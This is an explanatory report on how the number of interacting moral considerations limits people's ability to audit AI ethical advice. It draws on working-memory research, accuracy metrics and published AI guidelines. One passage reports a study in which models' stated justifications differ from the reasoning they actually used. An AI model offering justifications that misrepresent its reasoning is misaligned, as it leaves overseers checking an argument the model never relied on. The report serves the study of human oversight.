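# How the number of relevant considerations affects people's ability to audit AI ethical decisions

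## What does it take to audit an AI's ethical decision, and how is accuracy measured?

AI systems increasingly give advice on questions with a moral side, such as whom a hospital should treat first, whether a company should admit a mistake, or how frank to be with someone in distress. An audit is a check of a decision that an AI has already made, and of its stated reasons, against some standard. The auditor evaluates an existing answer instead of working one out from scratch.

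She mostly checks considerations, which are facts that count for or against an action, such as a promise someone made or a harm someone could prevent. A case may contain two considerations or twenty. Considerations interact when the presence of one changes the weight or direction of another. For instance, a promise of secrecy loses much of its weight if the secret hides a crime.

An AI's ethical decision is presumably harder to audit when it involves more considerations, and harder still when those considerations interact. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this directly by varying the number of moral considerations in an AI's decision and measuring how accurately people audit it. The evidence comes from related research on memory, many-factor judgement, the checking of AI explanations, annotation and group discussion, and applying any of it to ethical audits requires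 some extrapolation.

### A father's gene test

In a hypothetical case, a man's genetic test at a hospital shows a variant that causes a serious disease. Each of his children had a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. His adult daughter is a patient at the same hospital and doesn't know about the test. A doctor asks the hospital's medical AI whether to tell her. The AI advises against it and gives a page of reasons, and a member of the hospital's ethics committee has to audit that advice.

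In the simple version of the case the auditor faces only the first four considerations below. The crowded version adds the other four.

| Consideration | The fact | Taken alone, it counts |
|---|---|---|
| His refusal | The father has told the doctor not to inform her | against telling |
| Her preventable harm | She may fall ill, and a warning could spare her some of that | for telling |
| The promise of secrecy | The doctor promised before the test to keep the result private | against telling |
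| The family's relations | The news would probably cause a lasting rift | against telling |
| Treatability | Early treatment greatly lowers the risk | for telling |
| Her pregnancy | She is ten weeks pregnant, and the child may inherit the variant too | for telling, and soon |
| His misunderstanding | He believes that only sons can inherit the variant | neither way |
| Legal duty | Local law obliges the doctor to weigh a relative's interest in a warning | for telling, weakly |

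Two interactions between the considerations matter most. First, the harm of not warning the daughter depends on whether the illness can be treated. If it can, she could lose the chance to stay well. If it can't, a warning would give her time to plan her life but spare her little of the illness. Second, the father's misunderstanding weakens his refusal. Doctors respect a patient's refusal largely because it expresses his informed choice, and this man refused because he believed his daughter was never at risk. His misunderstanding also creates an option besides telling or not telling her, which is to explain the test to him properly and ask again.

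Made-up numbers can illustrate how the verdict depends on interactions between considerations, though philosophers dispute whether moral reasons add up at all. If the refusal has a weight of 5 against telling her, the promise 2 and the family's relations 1, and preventable harm has a weight of 3 in favour, the balance is 5 against and the AI's advice looks right. If treatability raises the weight of the harm from 3 to 7, the balance is still 1 against. If instead the misunderstanding lowers the weight of the refusal from 5 to 2, the balance is 2 against. With both changes, the balance is 2 in favour of telling her. An auditor who catches only one of these interactions will approve advice that should be rejected, even though everything the auditor checked was correct.

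The opportunities for such misses grow quickly with the number of considerations. Four considerations form 6 pairs, 4 triples and one group of all four, or 11 combinations of two or more. Eight form 28 pairs, nearly five times as many, and 247 combinations, more than twenty-two times as many. In general, *n* considerations form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations. The second formula counts all 2ⁿ subsets except the empty one and the *n* with a single member.

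Those counts are an upper limit, and probably a very high one, because the considerations in most combinations don't affect each other in a real case. The damage to the family's relations is about the same whatever the law requires, and the daughter's pregnancy doesn't make the doctor's promise more binding. Some considerations also overlap. The refusal and the promise both protect the father's control over his own medical information, so an auditor may reasonably treat them almost as one. A single overriding fact can also make the rest irrelevant, as a law that flatly forbade disclosure might. Perhaps only a handful of the 28 pairs in the crowded version deserve thought, but the auditor has to work out which ones, with a working memory that holds only a few things at once.

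The number of considerations in a case differs from the order of an interaction, which is how many factors a person must think about together to get the answer. If the weight of a harm depends on treatability, the interaction has order two. If the only treatment is dangerous during pregnancy, the weight of the harm depends jointly on treatability and pregnancy, and the order is three. A case with three considerations that all interact might be harder to audit than a case with eight that the auditor can deal with one at a time.

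Length of text is also a separate variable, since a writer can pack eight considerations into a paragraph or spread two over five pages. An experimenter who adds considerations to a case will usually add words as well. If accuracy then falls, the cause could be the extra considerations, the extra reading, or some interaction that the new considerations introduced. Experimenters can separate these causes only by varying one while holding the other two constant.

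### Noticing, checking, weighing

Auditing an AI's ethical decision involves three fairly different tasks. The auditor must identify what matters, including anything the AI left out, check each point the AI made, and judge whether the conclusion follows when all the considerations are weighed together. Someone may do one of these tasks well and another badly, so a study of one task provides little evidence about the others.

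An auditor can't notice an omission, a consideration or step that the reasoning should have included but didn't, from the AI's text alone. If the text never mentions that the father misunderstood his test, that gap makes no sentence false and no step visibly wrong. She can find it only by using something from outside the text, such as the clinic's notes or her own sense of what such cases involve. Checking a stated point is more like looking something up. She might check whether he did refuse, whether the law requires what the AI claims, or whether a fact counts in the direction given. She can settle these questions one at a time and forget each answer before going on to the next. To check the weighing, she has to keep the answers in mind together, because the weighing ends in an overall verdict, a single judgement of the whole case, and interactions between considerations matter there.

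Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, similarly divide an AI's moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying morally relevant facts, turning those facts into considerations, weighing considerations that conflict, and recommending an action that coheres with the weighing. An auditor who looks for omissions is testing the first two abilities, and one who checks the weighing is testing the last two. The point-by-point check doesn't clearly correspond to any of the four, but an auditor needs it because a model can base a good kind of consideration on a false fact.

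*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) provides some evidence of where the flaws tend to lie. It tested nine models on 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly preferred answer. A judge model identified the type of argument each response relied on, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and wrote critical questions suited to that type. The model under test answered them, and two AI judges used the philosopher Trudy Govier's criteria to score whether the premises were acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. The models scored well above the minimum on all three criteria, and their failures were concentrated on sufficiency.

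Govier's criteria fit the auditor's tasks fairly well. An auditor can assess acceptability and relevance one premise at a time. Sufficiency depends on all the premises together, so an argument can fail it even when every premise is true and relevant. If the result holds more widely, a disproportionate share of the flaws in AI moral arguments are ones an auditor can find only by considering the whole argument at once. Two AI judges did the scoring, and people decided the cases where the judges disagreed about a failure. The study therefore shows where the flaws are, but not whether a human auditor would find them.

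In the same study, Henselmans and colleagues separated the reasoning a model produced before its verdict from the justification it gave with the verdict. For every model whose reasoning they could score, the two relied on different types of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, and the justification was harder to defend than the reasoning. An auditor who sees only the justification may therefore be examining an argument the model did not use. The size of the gap is uncertain because a single AI judge classified the arguments and the developers of two of the models release only a summary of the reasoning. Even so, auditing stated reasons checks an argument and is at best an indirect check on whatever process produced the decision.

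### Who audits, and against what

Annotators do much of the auditing. Companies pay them to rate or label large numbers of AI answers, often so that developers can train or test a model on the ratings. Evaluators at AI companies, universities and public institutes examine fewer answers more closely, usually before or shortly after a model's release. Overseers monitor a system while it is in use.

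Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to address risks that remain despite technical safeguards (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of an AI system in a specific task, and includes normative judgements about justice and fairness. Gaube and colleagues expect organisations to divide this work. An operator may watch single outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers follow the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors how operators and developers communicate. In the gene case, the committee member is the domain expert reviewing a borderline case.

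They argue that whether an auditor catches a bad decision depends on how detectable the error is, whether she can identify it, and whether she can do anything effective about it. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, creating an illusion of control. The number of relevant considerations most directly affects detectability. A hospital could train its committee well and give it a veto, but this would help little if the error lay in an interaction between considerations that no member thought of.

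An auditor also needs a standard, and published standards increasingly rely on weighing considerations. Suppose the hospital's AI had to follow the rule "never disclose a test result without the patient's written consent". The auditor could check compliance in a minute by looking for the consent form. If the AI is instead told to weigh the patient's confidentiality against his relatives' interests, the auditor has to redo at least enough of the weighing to judge whether the AI did it reasonably.

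Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved furthest in this direction. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the company's earlier guidance was a list of standalone principles, and it now prefers to explain its reasons so that a model can apply broad principles to new situations. Anthropic uses the resulting document, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in training and treats it as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that rules make violations easier to identify, whereas judgement adapts better to unforeseen cases "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". They keep a small set of absolute prohibitions, for example on help with biological weapons, and think clear rules make most sense where errors would be severe enough that evaluability becomes critical.

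Askell and colleagues list fourteen values that the model may have to weigh against each other, including privacy, autonomy, the prevention of harm and the protection of vulnerable groups. Fourteen values form 91 pairs. They also list eight factors that affect how much weight a potential harm deserves: its probability, how much difference the model's own action makes, the harm's severity and reversibility, its breadth, whether the model is its proximate cause, whether anyone consented, how far the model is responsible, and how vulnerable the people involved are. These factors are in effect interactions, because they change how much the same harm counts. It counts less if the only person at risk has agreed to the risk, and more if it cannot be undone. Even the order of priority among the model's main commitments, with safety first and ethics next, is "holistic rather than strict". Higher priorities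 generally dominate lower ones but do not cancel them, so an auditor cannot determine the right answer from the ranking alone.

Lawyers call this the distinction between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with care. Yuval Shany applies it to Claude's constitution and finds mostly broad standards, in an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

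OpenAI's position is more mixed, combining model judgment with explicit rules. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The aim, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is for models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The company retired most of its detailed style guidance but added an updated chain of command that settles which instructions apply when they conflict, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Most of the rules survive as defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin's *OpenAI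 rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and thinks they are philosophically close and the change is smaller than it looks. He agrees that the five values often conflict and that the Spec is therefore about trade-offs, but he finds that the values are still rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasizes character. That seems the fairer reading. Anthropic has clearly shifted from rules to values, while OpenAI has done so only partly.

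Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. An example in which all five values support the same answer doesn't help an auditor judge the gene case, where they conflict. Human agency alone supports both the father's control of his own information and the daughter's power to make choices about her health and her pregnancy. Auditors also can't assume that a model follows the published guidance, since OpenAI and Anthropic both concede that their models' behaviour can fall short of it.

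### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

To score an auditor, a researcher has to know which of the AI's decisions were wrong. Informed people disagree about the correct answer to ethical questions, so researchers use a substitute for it.

One substitute is the planted error, a flaw that researchers insert into a sound analysis to see whether people find it. In the gene case, a researcher might delete any mention of the father's misunderstanding, or have the analysis mention the treatment but ignore it in the conclusion. Since the researcher made the flaw, she knows where it is. The auditors read a mixture of flawed and sound analyses and flag the ones they think are flawed.

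An auditor who flags every case will catch every flaw, so measuring accuracy also requires counting the sound cases she flags. Psychologists do this with sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It shows how well she distinguishes flawed cases from sound ones, separately from her general readiness to report flaws. It is calculated from the hit rate, which is the share of flawed cases she flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases she flags.

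d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of one half becomes 0, larger proportions become positive numbers, and smaller ones become negative. If an auditor flags 80% of flawed cases and 40% of sound ones, her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or 1.09. If a second auditor flags 50% of flawed cases and 14% of sound ones, his d′ is 0 − (−1.08), or 1.08. The two distinguish flawed cases from sound ones about equally well, but the second needs to be more suspicious before he flags a case. A d′ of 0 means that an auditor flags flawed and sound cases at the same rate.

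The simple percentage of correct answers can hide this. If half of the cases are flawed, she is right 70% of the time and he 68%. If only one case in ten is flawed, she is right 62% of the time and he about 82%, though neither has become any better or worse at the task. For crowded cases the distinction matters a good deal. Every added consideration is one more thing to object to, so auditors might flag more as cases grow, catch more of the planted errors in the process, and discern no better than before. A study that reports only the share of errors caught would record an improvement. (The formula itself rests on an assumption, that the signs of a flaw vary along two bell curves of equal width, one for flawed cases and one for sound. Researchers can test this if auditors also report how confident they are.)

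Planted errors cover a limited range of flaws, and no formula can correct for this. Experimenters can plant only flaws they have thought of, and they favour ones that nobody will dispute. They can easily delete a fact, for example, but slightly excessive respect for the father's refusal is harder to plant because reasonable readers might defend it. Yet a capable AI may make exactly that kind of error. The "sound" versions can also contain flaws, and an auditor who correctly reports one is then scored as raising a false alarm.

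Researchers can also ask experts what a good analysis should contain, instead of planting errors. The experts write criteria, each a narrow and usually yes-or-no question about a decision or its reasoning, such as whether the response considers that the father misunderstood the test. A list of these criteria, often weighted by importance, is called a rubric. MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses rubrics written by professional philosophers, with 10 to 30 criteria per case. An automated judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. Researchers could use the same rubric to score a human auditor by the share of points missing from the response that she notices.

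The expert philosophers' rubrics may be incomplete. Zhu and Lazar had eleven AI models write their own rubrics for the MoReBench dilemmas. In the 100 cases that looked most favourable to the philosophers, they found 5,748 criteria unique to the models' rubrics and 2,542 unique to the philosophers'. They also report that 44% of the human rubrics break the benchmark's own requirement of generality, and that rewriting those rubrics to comply raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. An auditor scored against such a rubric could lose marks over wording, or get no credit for catching a real omission that the philosophers had also missed.

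The ratio should be read with care because a criterion can be unique without being important. Zhu and Lazar counted a criterion as unique when a measure of textual similarity and an AI judge agreed that it was. When models wrote rubrics instead of essays, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of the philosophers' content, and LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small and much older model, covered 81.2%. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that models have more moral knowledge than their essays show. It may equally suggest that covering a list is not very demanding, and they stress that moral reasoning is not a matter of naming as many considerations as possible. Yes-or-no criteria work well for testing whether an analysis notices considerations and for checking it point by point, but an analysis can satisfy them by mentioning both the treatment and the harm without ever connecting the two.

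A researcher with no expert list can still measure how often auditors agree with one another. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time regardless of what they are judging. Kappa (κ) corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce.

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

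A κ of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two auditors each judge the same 100 AI decisions and give the same verdict on 86 of them. If each approves 50 and rejects 50, they would agree half the time by chance (0.5 × 0.5 for joint approvals plus 0.5 × 0.5 for joint rejections), so κ is (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.72. If each approves 90 and rejects 10 but they still agree on 86, chance agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82, and κ falls to 0.04 / 0.18, or 0.22.

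The two AI judges in the experiment by Henselmans and colleagues agreed on 89.6% of their decisions about whether a defence had failed. Whether that is much better than chance depends on how often they reported a failure. If each judge reported failure for half of the defences, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.79. But if they each reported it for only one in twenty, two judges deciding at random at that rate would have agreed slightly more often than these two did, 90.5% of the time.

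Auditors can have a high κ and still be wrong. If no member of the ethics committee knows that a daughter can inherit the variant, they may all wrongly approve the AI's advice. When two auditors disagree, the cause may be that one overlooked the treatment, or that both saw everything but one cares more about keeping promises, and κ does not distinguish between the two. Cases with more considerations give auditors more to overlook and more to weigh differently, so a fall in agreement as considerations are added would not by itself show that anyone was auditing badly.

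Consistency can be measured with a single auditor. A researcher gives her the same case twice, some weeks apart, or changes the wording or the order of the considerations, and checks whether her verdict changes. If it does when nothing relevant has changed, one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if the researcher doesn't know which. But an auditor who always approves the AI's advice is perfectly consistent and catches no mistakes. The measure can also penalise good judgement if the researcher changes more than the presentation of the case. For example, an auditor may be right to reject advice she previously approved after learning that the father thought only sons were at risk. Henselmans and colleagues recorded whether each model held a stable position under questioning, but kept the result out of their quality scores because revising a position in light of a new consideration is a legitimate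 part of moral argument.

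## How many interacting factors can a person hold in mind?

Psychologists have put the limit of working memory at seven items, four chunks or four variables, depending on the task. An ethics committee member who audits the AI's advice about the father's gene test needs to relate the considerations to one another. She doesn't need to memorise them, because she can look back at the page, but the best-known experiments mostly tested remembering.

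### From seven items to four chunks

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed two groups of experiments that both seemed to show a limit of about seven. In one group, people heard a single tone and identified it from a known set. They rarely confused four tones but often confused five or more, and Miller estimated that most people can tell about six pitches apart without error. In the other group, people heard a list of digits, letters or words and immediately repeated it in order, managing about seven items.

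Miller thought the resemblance between the limits on identifying tones and repeating lists was probably a coincidence. The amount of information in the items sets the limit when people identify tones, but it matters much less when they repeat lists. People can repeat about nine binary digits and about five short words, though a word carries far more information than a binary digit. Memory is limited by the number of chunks, where a chunk is several items that a person stores and handles as one.

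He also described what happens when people judge two things at once. Listeners conveyed about 2.5 bits of information when they judged only the pitch of a tone and 2.3 when they judged only its loudness (one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers). When they judged both, they conveyed 3.1 bits in total instead of the 4.8 one might expect. The second variable increased the total but made each judgement less precise. Pitch and loudness were separate questions, so extra variables can reduce accuracy even when they don't interact. However, judging a brief tone is very different from auditing a page of reasons, which the auditor can reread.

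The figure of seven probably overstates how much people hold in mind at one moment. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, pointed out that people who have time to attend to a list rehearse it silently and group its items into chunks. The twelve letters "fbicbsibmirs", for example, become four chunks for someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Researchers can prevent most of this grouping by showing a large array of letters too briefly for people to organise it, or by having people repeat a meaningless word while they take in a list. People then remember three to five chunks on average, with individuals ranging from about two to six. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a similar result from Chen and Cowan, whose participants recalled about three chunks when they couldn't rehearse, regardless of the list's length or whether the chunks were single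 words or well-learned pairs.

Researchers still disagree about what kind of limit this is. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, some think people have a fixed number of memory slots, roughly four, and forget whatever doesn't fit, while others think people spread a shared resource more thinly as items accumulate. On the first view, an auditor would forget some of the eight considerations in the gene case, whereas on the second, the auditor might keep all eight but remember only vaguely how strong the legal duty was.

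The experimenters behind both figures took the material away before testing people's memory of it, so neither figure is a direct limit on auditing. Cowan deliberately excluded experiments in which the array stayed visible during recall, and an auditor with the AI's reasons in front of her is in that situation.

Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list and very rarely by giving a word that hadn't been on it. Longer lists damaged their memory for bindings, the temporary links between each word and its place, but left their memory for the words themselves intact. An overloaded auditor might similarly remember that a case contains a refusal and a misunderstanding but forget that the refusal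 was based on the misunderstanding.

### The load of a single step

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, proposed that mental load depends on relational complexity, the number of variables a person must relate at the same time in the hardest step of a task. Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on money, a person relates two variables, the money and the choice. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more to someone with plenty of money, there are three. If hunger also makes people extravagant, but only when they aren't really poor, there are four.

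On this theory, a task's difficulty depends on how much a person has to relate in a single step, rather than on the number of steps. Counting a box of peas takes many steps but is easy because each step relates very little. The sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" is short but hard to understand. A reader has to work out all at once who saw, who met and who slept, because no verb has a clear subject until the whole sentence makes sense.

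Halford and colleagues estimate that adults can relate about four variables at once, though they call this a soft limit. Part of their evidence is the same kind of memory research that Cowan reviewed. They also cite a small survey of academic staff and graduate students who had experience with statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on others. The survey asked for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten people said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. A three-way interaction relates four variables, because it involves three factors and an outcome. The survey is weak evidence by itself, since people may misjudge what they can do.

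A description can contain more variables than a person has to relate at once. Halford and colleagues test for this by checking whether the facts can be split into simpler relations without losing information. Suppose that John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts involve three variables (person, game and place), but the game alone determines the place. One can therefore split the facts into two lists, who plays what and where each game happens, and rebuild the original three facts from them. Now suppose that Mark also played soccer at the school. Rebuilding from the two lists then produces a false fact, that John played soccer at the school, so a person has to consider all three variables together.

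The fourth fact makes the whole set more complex, even though it looks just like the others. A new fact can also make an ethical case more complex, such as when the auditor learns that the only treatment is dangerous during pregnancy.

### Thirty academics and some bar charts

*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues, 2005) is the most direct test of the limit. Each problem paired a bar chart of invented results on an everyday topic with an incomplete description, and participants chose the wording that matched the chart. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading this type of data. In one example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, which is a two-way interaction. A third factor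 could change the size of that difference, and a fourth could change the third factor's effect.

Interactions suit the purpose because nobody can interpret their factors one at a time. More complex cases usually contain more material, and the design controlled for this. Every factor had two values, so a two-way interaction took four bars, a three-way eight and a four-way sixteen. The researchers compared a pair of two-way interactions with a single three-way one, and a pair of three-way interactions with a single four-way one. The two sides of each comparison had the same number of bars and, as nearly as possible, the same amount of text, so they differed mainly in how many factors the participant had to consider together.

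Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. Participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Their confidence fell as well. Some said they "kept losing information" on the harder problems, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study.

The drop in performance from three factors to four is more informative than the collapse at five. A complete chart of a five-way interaction needs 32 bars, so its size may have contributed to the collapse. The matched charts largely rule out size as an explanation for the earlier drop. Participants could also consult the chart while choosing their answers, so forgetting the data is unlikely to explain the decline.

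"Four variables" means slightly different things in the two papers. The 1998 theory counts the outcome as a variable, so a four-way interaction has five variables and should be slightly too complex to hold in mind. The 2005 experiment counts only the factors, and its descriptions encouraged people to treat a preference for fresh cake, including the outcome, as one thing. The difference matters little in practice. Experienced people seem to cope with three factors that jointly determine an answer, struggle with four and fail with five.

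None of the problems had any moral content, so applying the results to ethics takes some care. The participants knew that the factors interacted and had to describe how, while an auditor often has to discover that two considerations interact at all, which should be harder. Auditing may be easier in another respect, because an auditor may need to see only that the misunderstanding weakens the refusal, without knowing by how much, while every detail of the chart could matter to the right answer.

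Some evidence suggests that the ability to hold interacting factors in mind carries over from one kind of material to another. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* (Hansell, Halford and colleagues, 2015) tested 787 twins and siblings, mostly in their teens, on three tasks of graded complexity. They worked out who did what in complex sentences, put letters in order from a set of clues, and filled in a grid in which each symbol could appear only once in any row or column. Scores on the three tasks correlated with each other at between 0.40 and 0.56, and a combined score correlated at 0.61 with reasoning and 0.65 with IQ. An ability that general probably plays some part in moral cases. But the correlations are moderate, and they also mean that auditors will differ from one another, so a limit of four is an average and may be wrong for any particular person.

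Performance also seems to depend on what people have been doing. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* used ten ordering problems with three letters and ten with four. A participant might learn that B is less than G, G is greater than K and B is less than K, and have to produce the order G, K, B. According to the title, coming up with analogies between distant things made it easier to combine relations like these.

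### Working in steps and packing things together

People regularly reason about matters with far more than four variables, and Halford and colleagues explain this by two mental processes. In segmentation, a person breaks a task into steps that each stay within the limit and does them one at a time. In chunking, a person recodes several variables as one.

An auditor could work through much of the gene case by segmentation. Suppose she wants to judge whether the doctor should explain the test to the father and ask him again before doing anything else. The harm from waiting depends on whether the disease is treatable and on the pregnancy. The benefit of asking again depends on the father's misunderstanding, since he may change his mind if he learns that his daughter is at risk. The auditor can work out the harm, then the benefit, and then compare the two. Each step relates at most three variables,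 including the answer.

But she has to find those steps first, which can be the hard part. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, a reply to their critics, Halford and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find it maddening. With the days numbered from Sunday as 1, it is the same problem as x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which a schoolchild can solve (x is 4, so tomorrow is Wednesday). Halford and colleagues attribute the difference to planning. People have already learned the steps for solving an equation, but they must grasp the puzzle's whole structure before they can divide it into steps. The auditor who separated cost from benefit had already seen that the misunderstanding affects only the benefit. If the interactions in a case are unfamiliar, she may need to hold them all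 in mind before she can see that they can be considered separately.

Another drawback of chunking is that a person can't inspect the relations inside a chunk while treating it as a single unit, though they can still relate it to other things. For example, speed is distance divided by time, a relation between three variables, but a driver can read it as one number on a dial. The dial is enough for knowing the current speed, but to work out how the speed would change if the same journey took twice as long, the driver has to go back to distance and time.

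In the gene case, an auditor might combine the father's refusal and the doctor's promise into one chunk, "confidentiality". With the made-up weights used earlier, 5 for the refusal and 2 for the promise, confidentiality weighs 7 against telling the daughter. The father's misunderstanding should reduce the refusal to 2 and the total to 4. But it affects only one part of the chunk, and "confidentiality" sounds as important as before. If the auditor leaves the total at 7 and adds 1 for the family's relations, she has 8 against telling and 7 in favour, from preventable harm, so she approves the AI's advice. If she weighs the refusal and the promise separately, she has 5 against and 7 in favour, and should reject the advice.

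People who cannot segment or chunk a task fall back on a simpler version of it. Halford and colleagues compare this to running an experiment with three factors and then analysing them only two at a time. Most of the results would be correct, but the three-way interaction would be missing. A University of Queensland (2005) news release about the bar-chart study similarly warns that overloaded workers may simplify a task, leave out some of its aspects and so make the wrong decision. According to the release, the danger is greatest under time pressure and where unusual combinations of circumstances are likely.

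Even without overload, people tend to use the simplest representation that is adequate for the task, a principle that *Planning Following Stroke* calls cognitive economy. This may be a bigger problem in an audit than in the laboratory. The academics had to use all four factors to describe a four-way interaction properly, and they noticed when they lost track. An auditor can read the AI's reasons one by one, find each of them sound and approve the decision. She may never feel the academics' loss of confidence, because the task didn't force her to work out how the reasons interact.

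### Which objections leave the limit standing

Some objections to these figures concern the total number of variables. The psychologists Chalmers and McGonigle argued that on Halford's theory, putting eight items in order should require people to relate eight variables at once, which is plainly false. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* replies that the load depends on the hardest step. A person who has placed A before C and then learns that A also comes before B needs only to know whether B comes before C to order all three. People can build up a long series this way without ever relating more than three things at a time. The objection therefore shows that auditors aren't simply limited to four considerations in total, but it doesn't change the limit on how many they can relate at once.

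Experts routinely handle situations that overwhelm beginners, and they seem to do so by using larger chunks rather than more of them. Cowan cites research by Gobet and Simon that found this difference between expert chess players and other players. Experts draw on patterns in long-term memory, and each pattern takes up one place however much it contains. A committee member who has seen many disputes over genetic results may recognise an uninformed refusal at once, where a newcomer has to put together the refusal, the false belief and the link between them. The experienced member is still limited in how many chunks she can relate. Expertise also helps less with a new combination of facts. The participants in the 2005 experiment were experienced at interpreting interactions, but they had no ready-made chunks for the ones they were shown, and four factors still gave them trouble.

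Written notes remove most of the storage problem, which makes Miller's and Cowan's figures much less relevant. The bar-chart experiment suggests that notes help less with relating factors to one another, since its participants had the data in front of them. Notes help more when they change the steps a person takes. For example, young children are much better at working out the order of several objects when they can place blocks in a row as each clue arrives, because they only have to consider one relation at a time. Whether a rubric or other external aid can do the same for an ethical audit depends on how well someone has divided up the case beforehand.

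Researchers also dispute whether relating items has a limit of its own. Cowan thinks that storing and relating share one capacity, located in the focus of attention. *Processing capacity limits are not explained by storage limits* (2001), a reply from Halford's group, argues that the limit on relating does not reduce to the limit on storing. The dispute matters little to an auditor, since both sides put the number at about four. But that number is less certain than their agreement suggests. In a commentary printed with Cowan's article, Avons, Ward and Russo argued that the estimates vary too much between tasks to support a fixed capacity of four. The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone has long defended a limit of seven units, and the question was still open in 2024, when *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reported five experiments comparing his model with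 Cowan's.

Pascual-Leone made another objection that matters more for audits. If a person succeeds at a task that looks too complex, a defender of the theory can always say that she must have chunked or segmented it, so no result could count against the limit. Halford and colleagues answer that researchers must establish independently how people perform a task before they calculate its complexity. That is feasible for ordering letters or reading a bar chart, where the possible methods are few and well studied, but much harder for an ethical verdict. Two auditors can read the same page about the father and his daughter, and one may have to relate four separate considerations while the other recognises a familiar kind of case. A researcher who counted the interactions on the page would rate the task equally difficult for both.

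## Does human judgement get worse as the number of factors grows?

People can relate only about four variables at once, but that limit alone doesn't show that extra factors make their judgements worse. Someone who ignores half the factors loses little accuracy if that half hardly matters. Since the 1950s psychologists have measured accuracy more directly, mostly with judgements they can later compare with a fact, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or which horse won a race. No such fact exists for the gene case, but the research can still inform audits because it separates several ways a judgement with many factors can go wrong.

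### Knowledge and consistency

Much of this research uses the lens model, developed by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which describes how people use cues to infer something they can't observe directly. A doctor, for example, might infer pneumonia from a cough, a temperature and the sounds in the chest. Researchers record the cues, the true outcome and the doctor's judgement in many cases, and fit two equations that each use a weighted sum of the cues. The first predicts the outcome and the second predicts the doctor's judgement, so the weights in the second show how much each cue influenced the doctor.

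Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the formula that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 to relate a person's accuracy to these two equations:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Achievement, rₐ, is the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Rₑ, the predictability of the world, is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome. G, her knowledge, is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, and it is high when her weights resemble the right ones. Rₛ, her consistency, is how closely her answers follow her own equation. C covers what both equations miss. It rises above zero if, for instance, she responds correctly to an interaction between cues or uses a cue that the researchers didn't record.

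Suppose an auditor rates many AI recommendations, and an expert panel's ratings stand in for the true outcomes. The panel's ratings follow the listed considerations fairly closely (Rₑ = 0.8), the auditor's weights are close to the panel's (G = 0.9), and she applies them steadily (Rₛ = 0.9). If C is zero, her achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.65. Now suppose that longer cases make her less consistent, so that a promise counts heavily in one case and barely in the next. If Rₛ falls to 0.6 and nothing else changes, her achievement falls by a third, to 0.43. Her beliefs about what matters haven't changed, so asking about her principles wouldn't reveal the problem.

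The model is seriously limited for ethical audits because it gives each cue a fixed weight, whereas the weight of the father's refusal depends on whether he understood the test. If an auditor handles that interaction perfectly, this skill shows up mainly in C, which most researchers have treated as a residual.

### What happens with more than three cues

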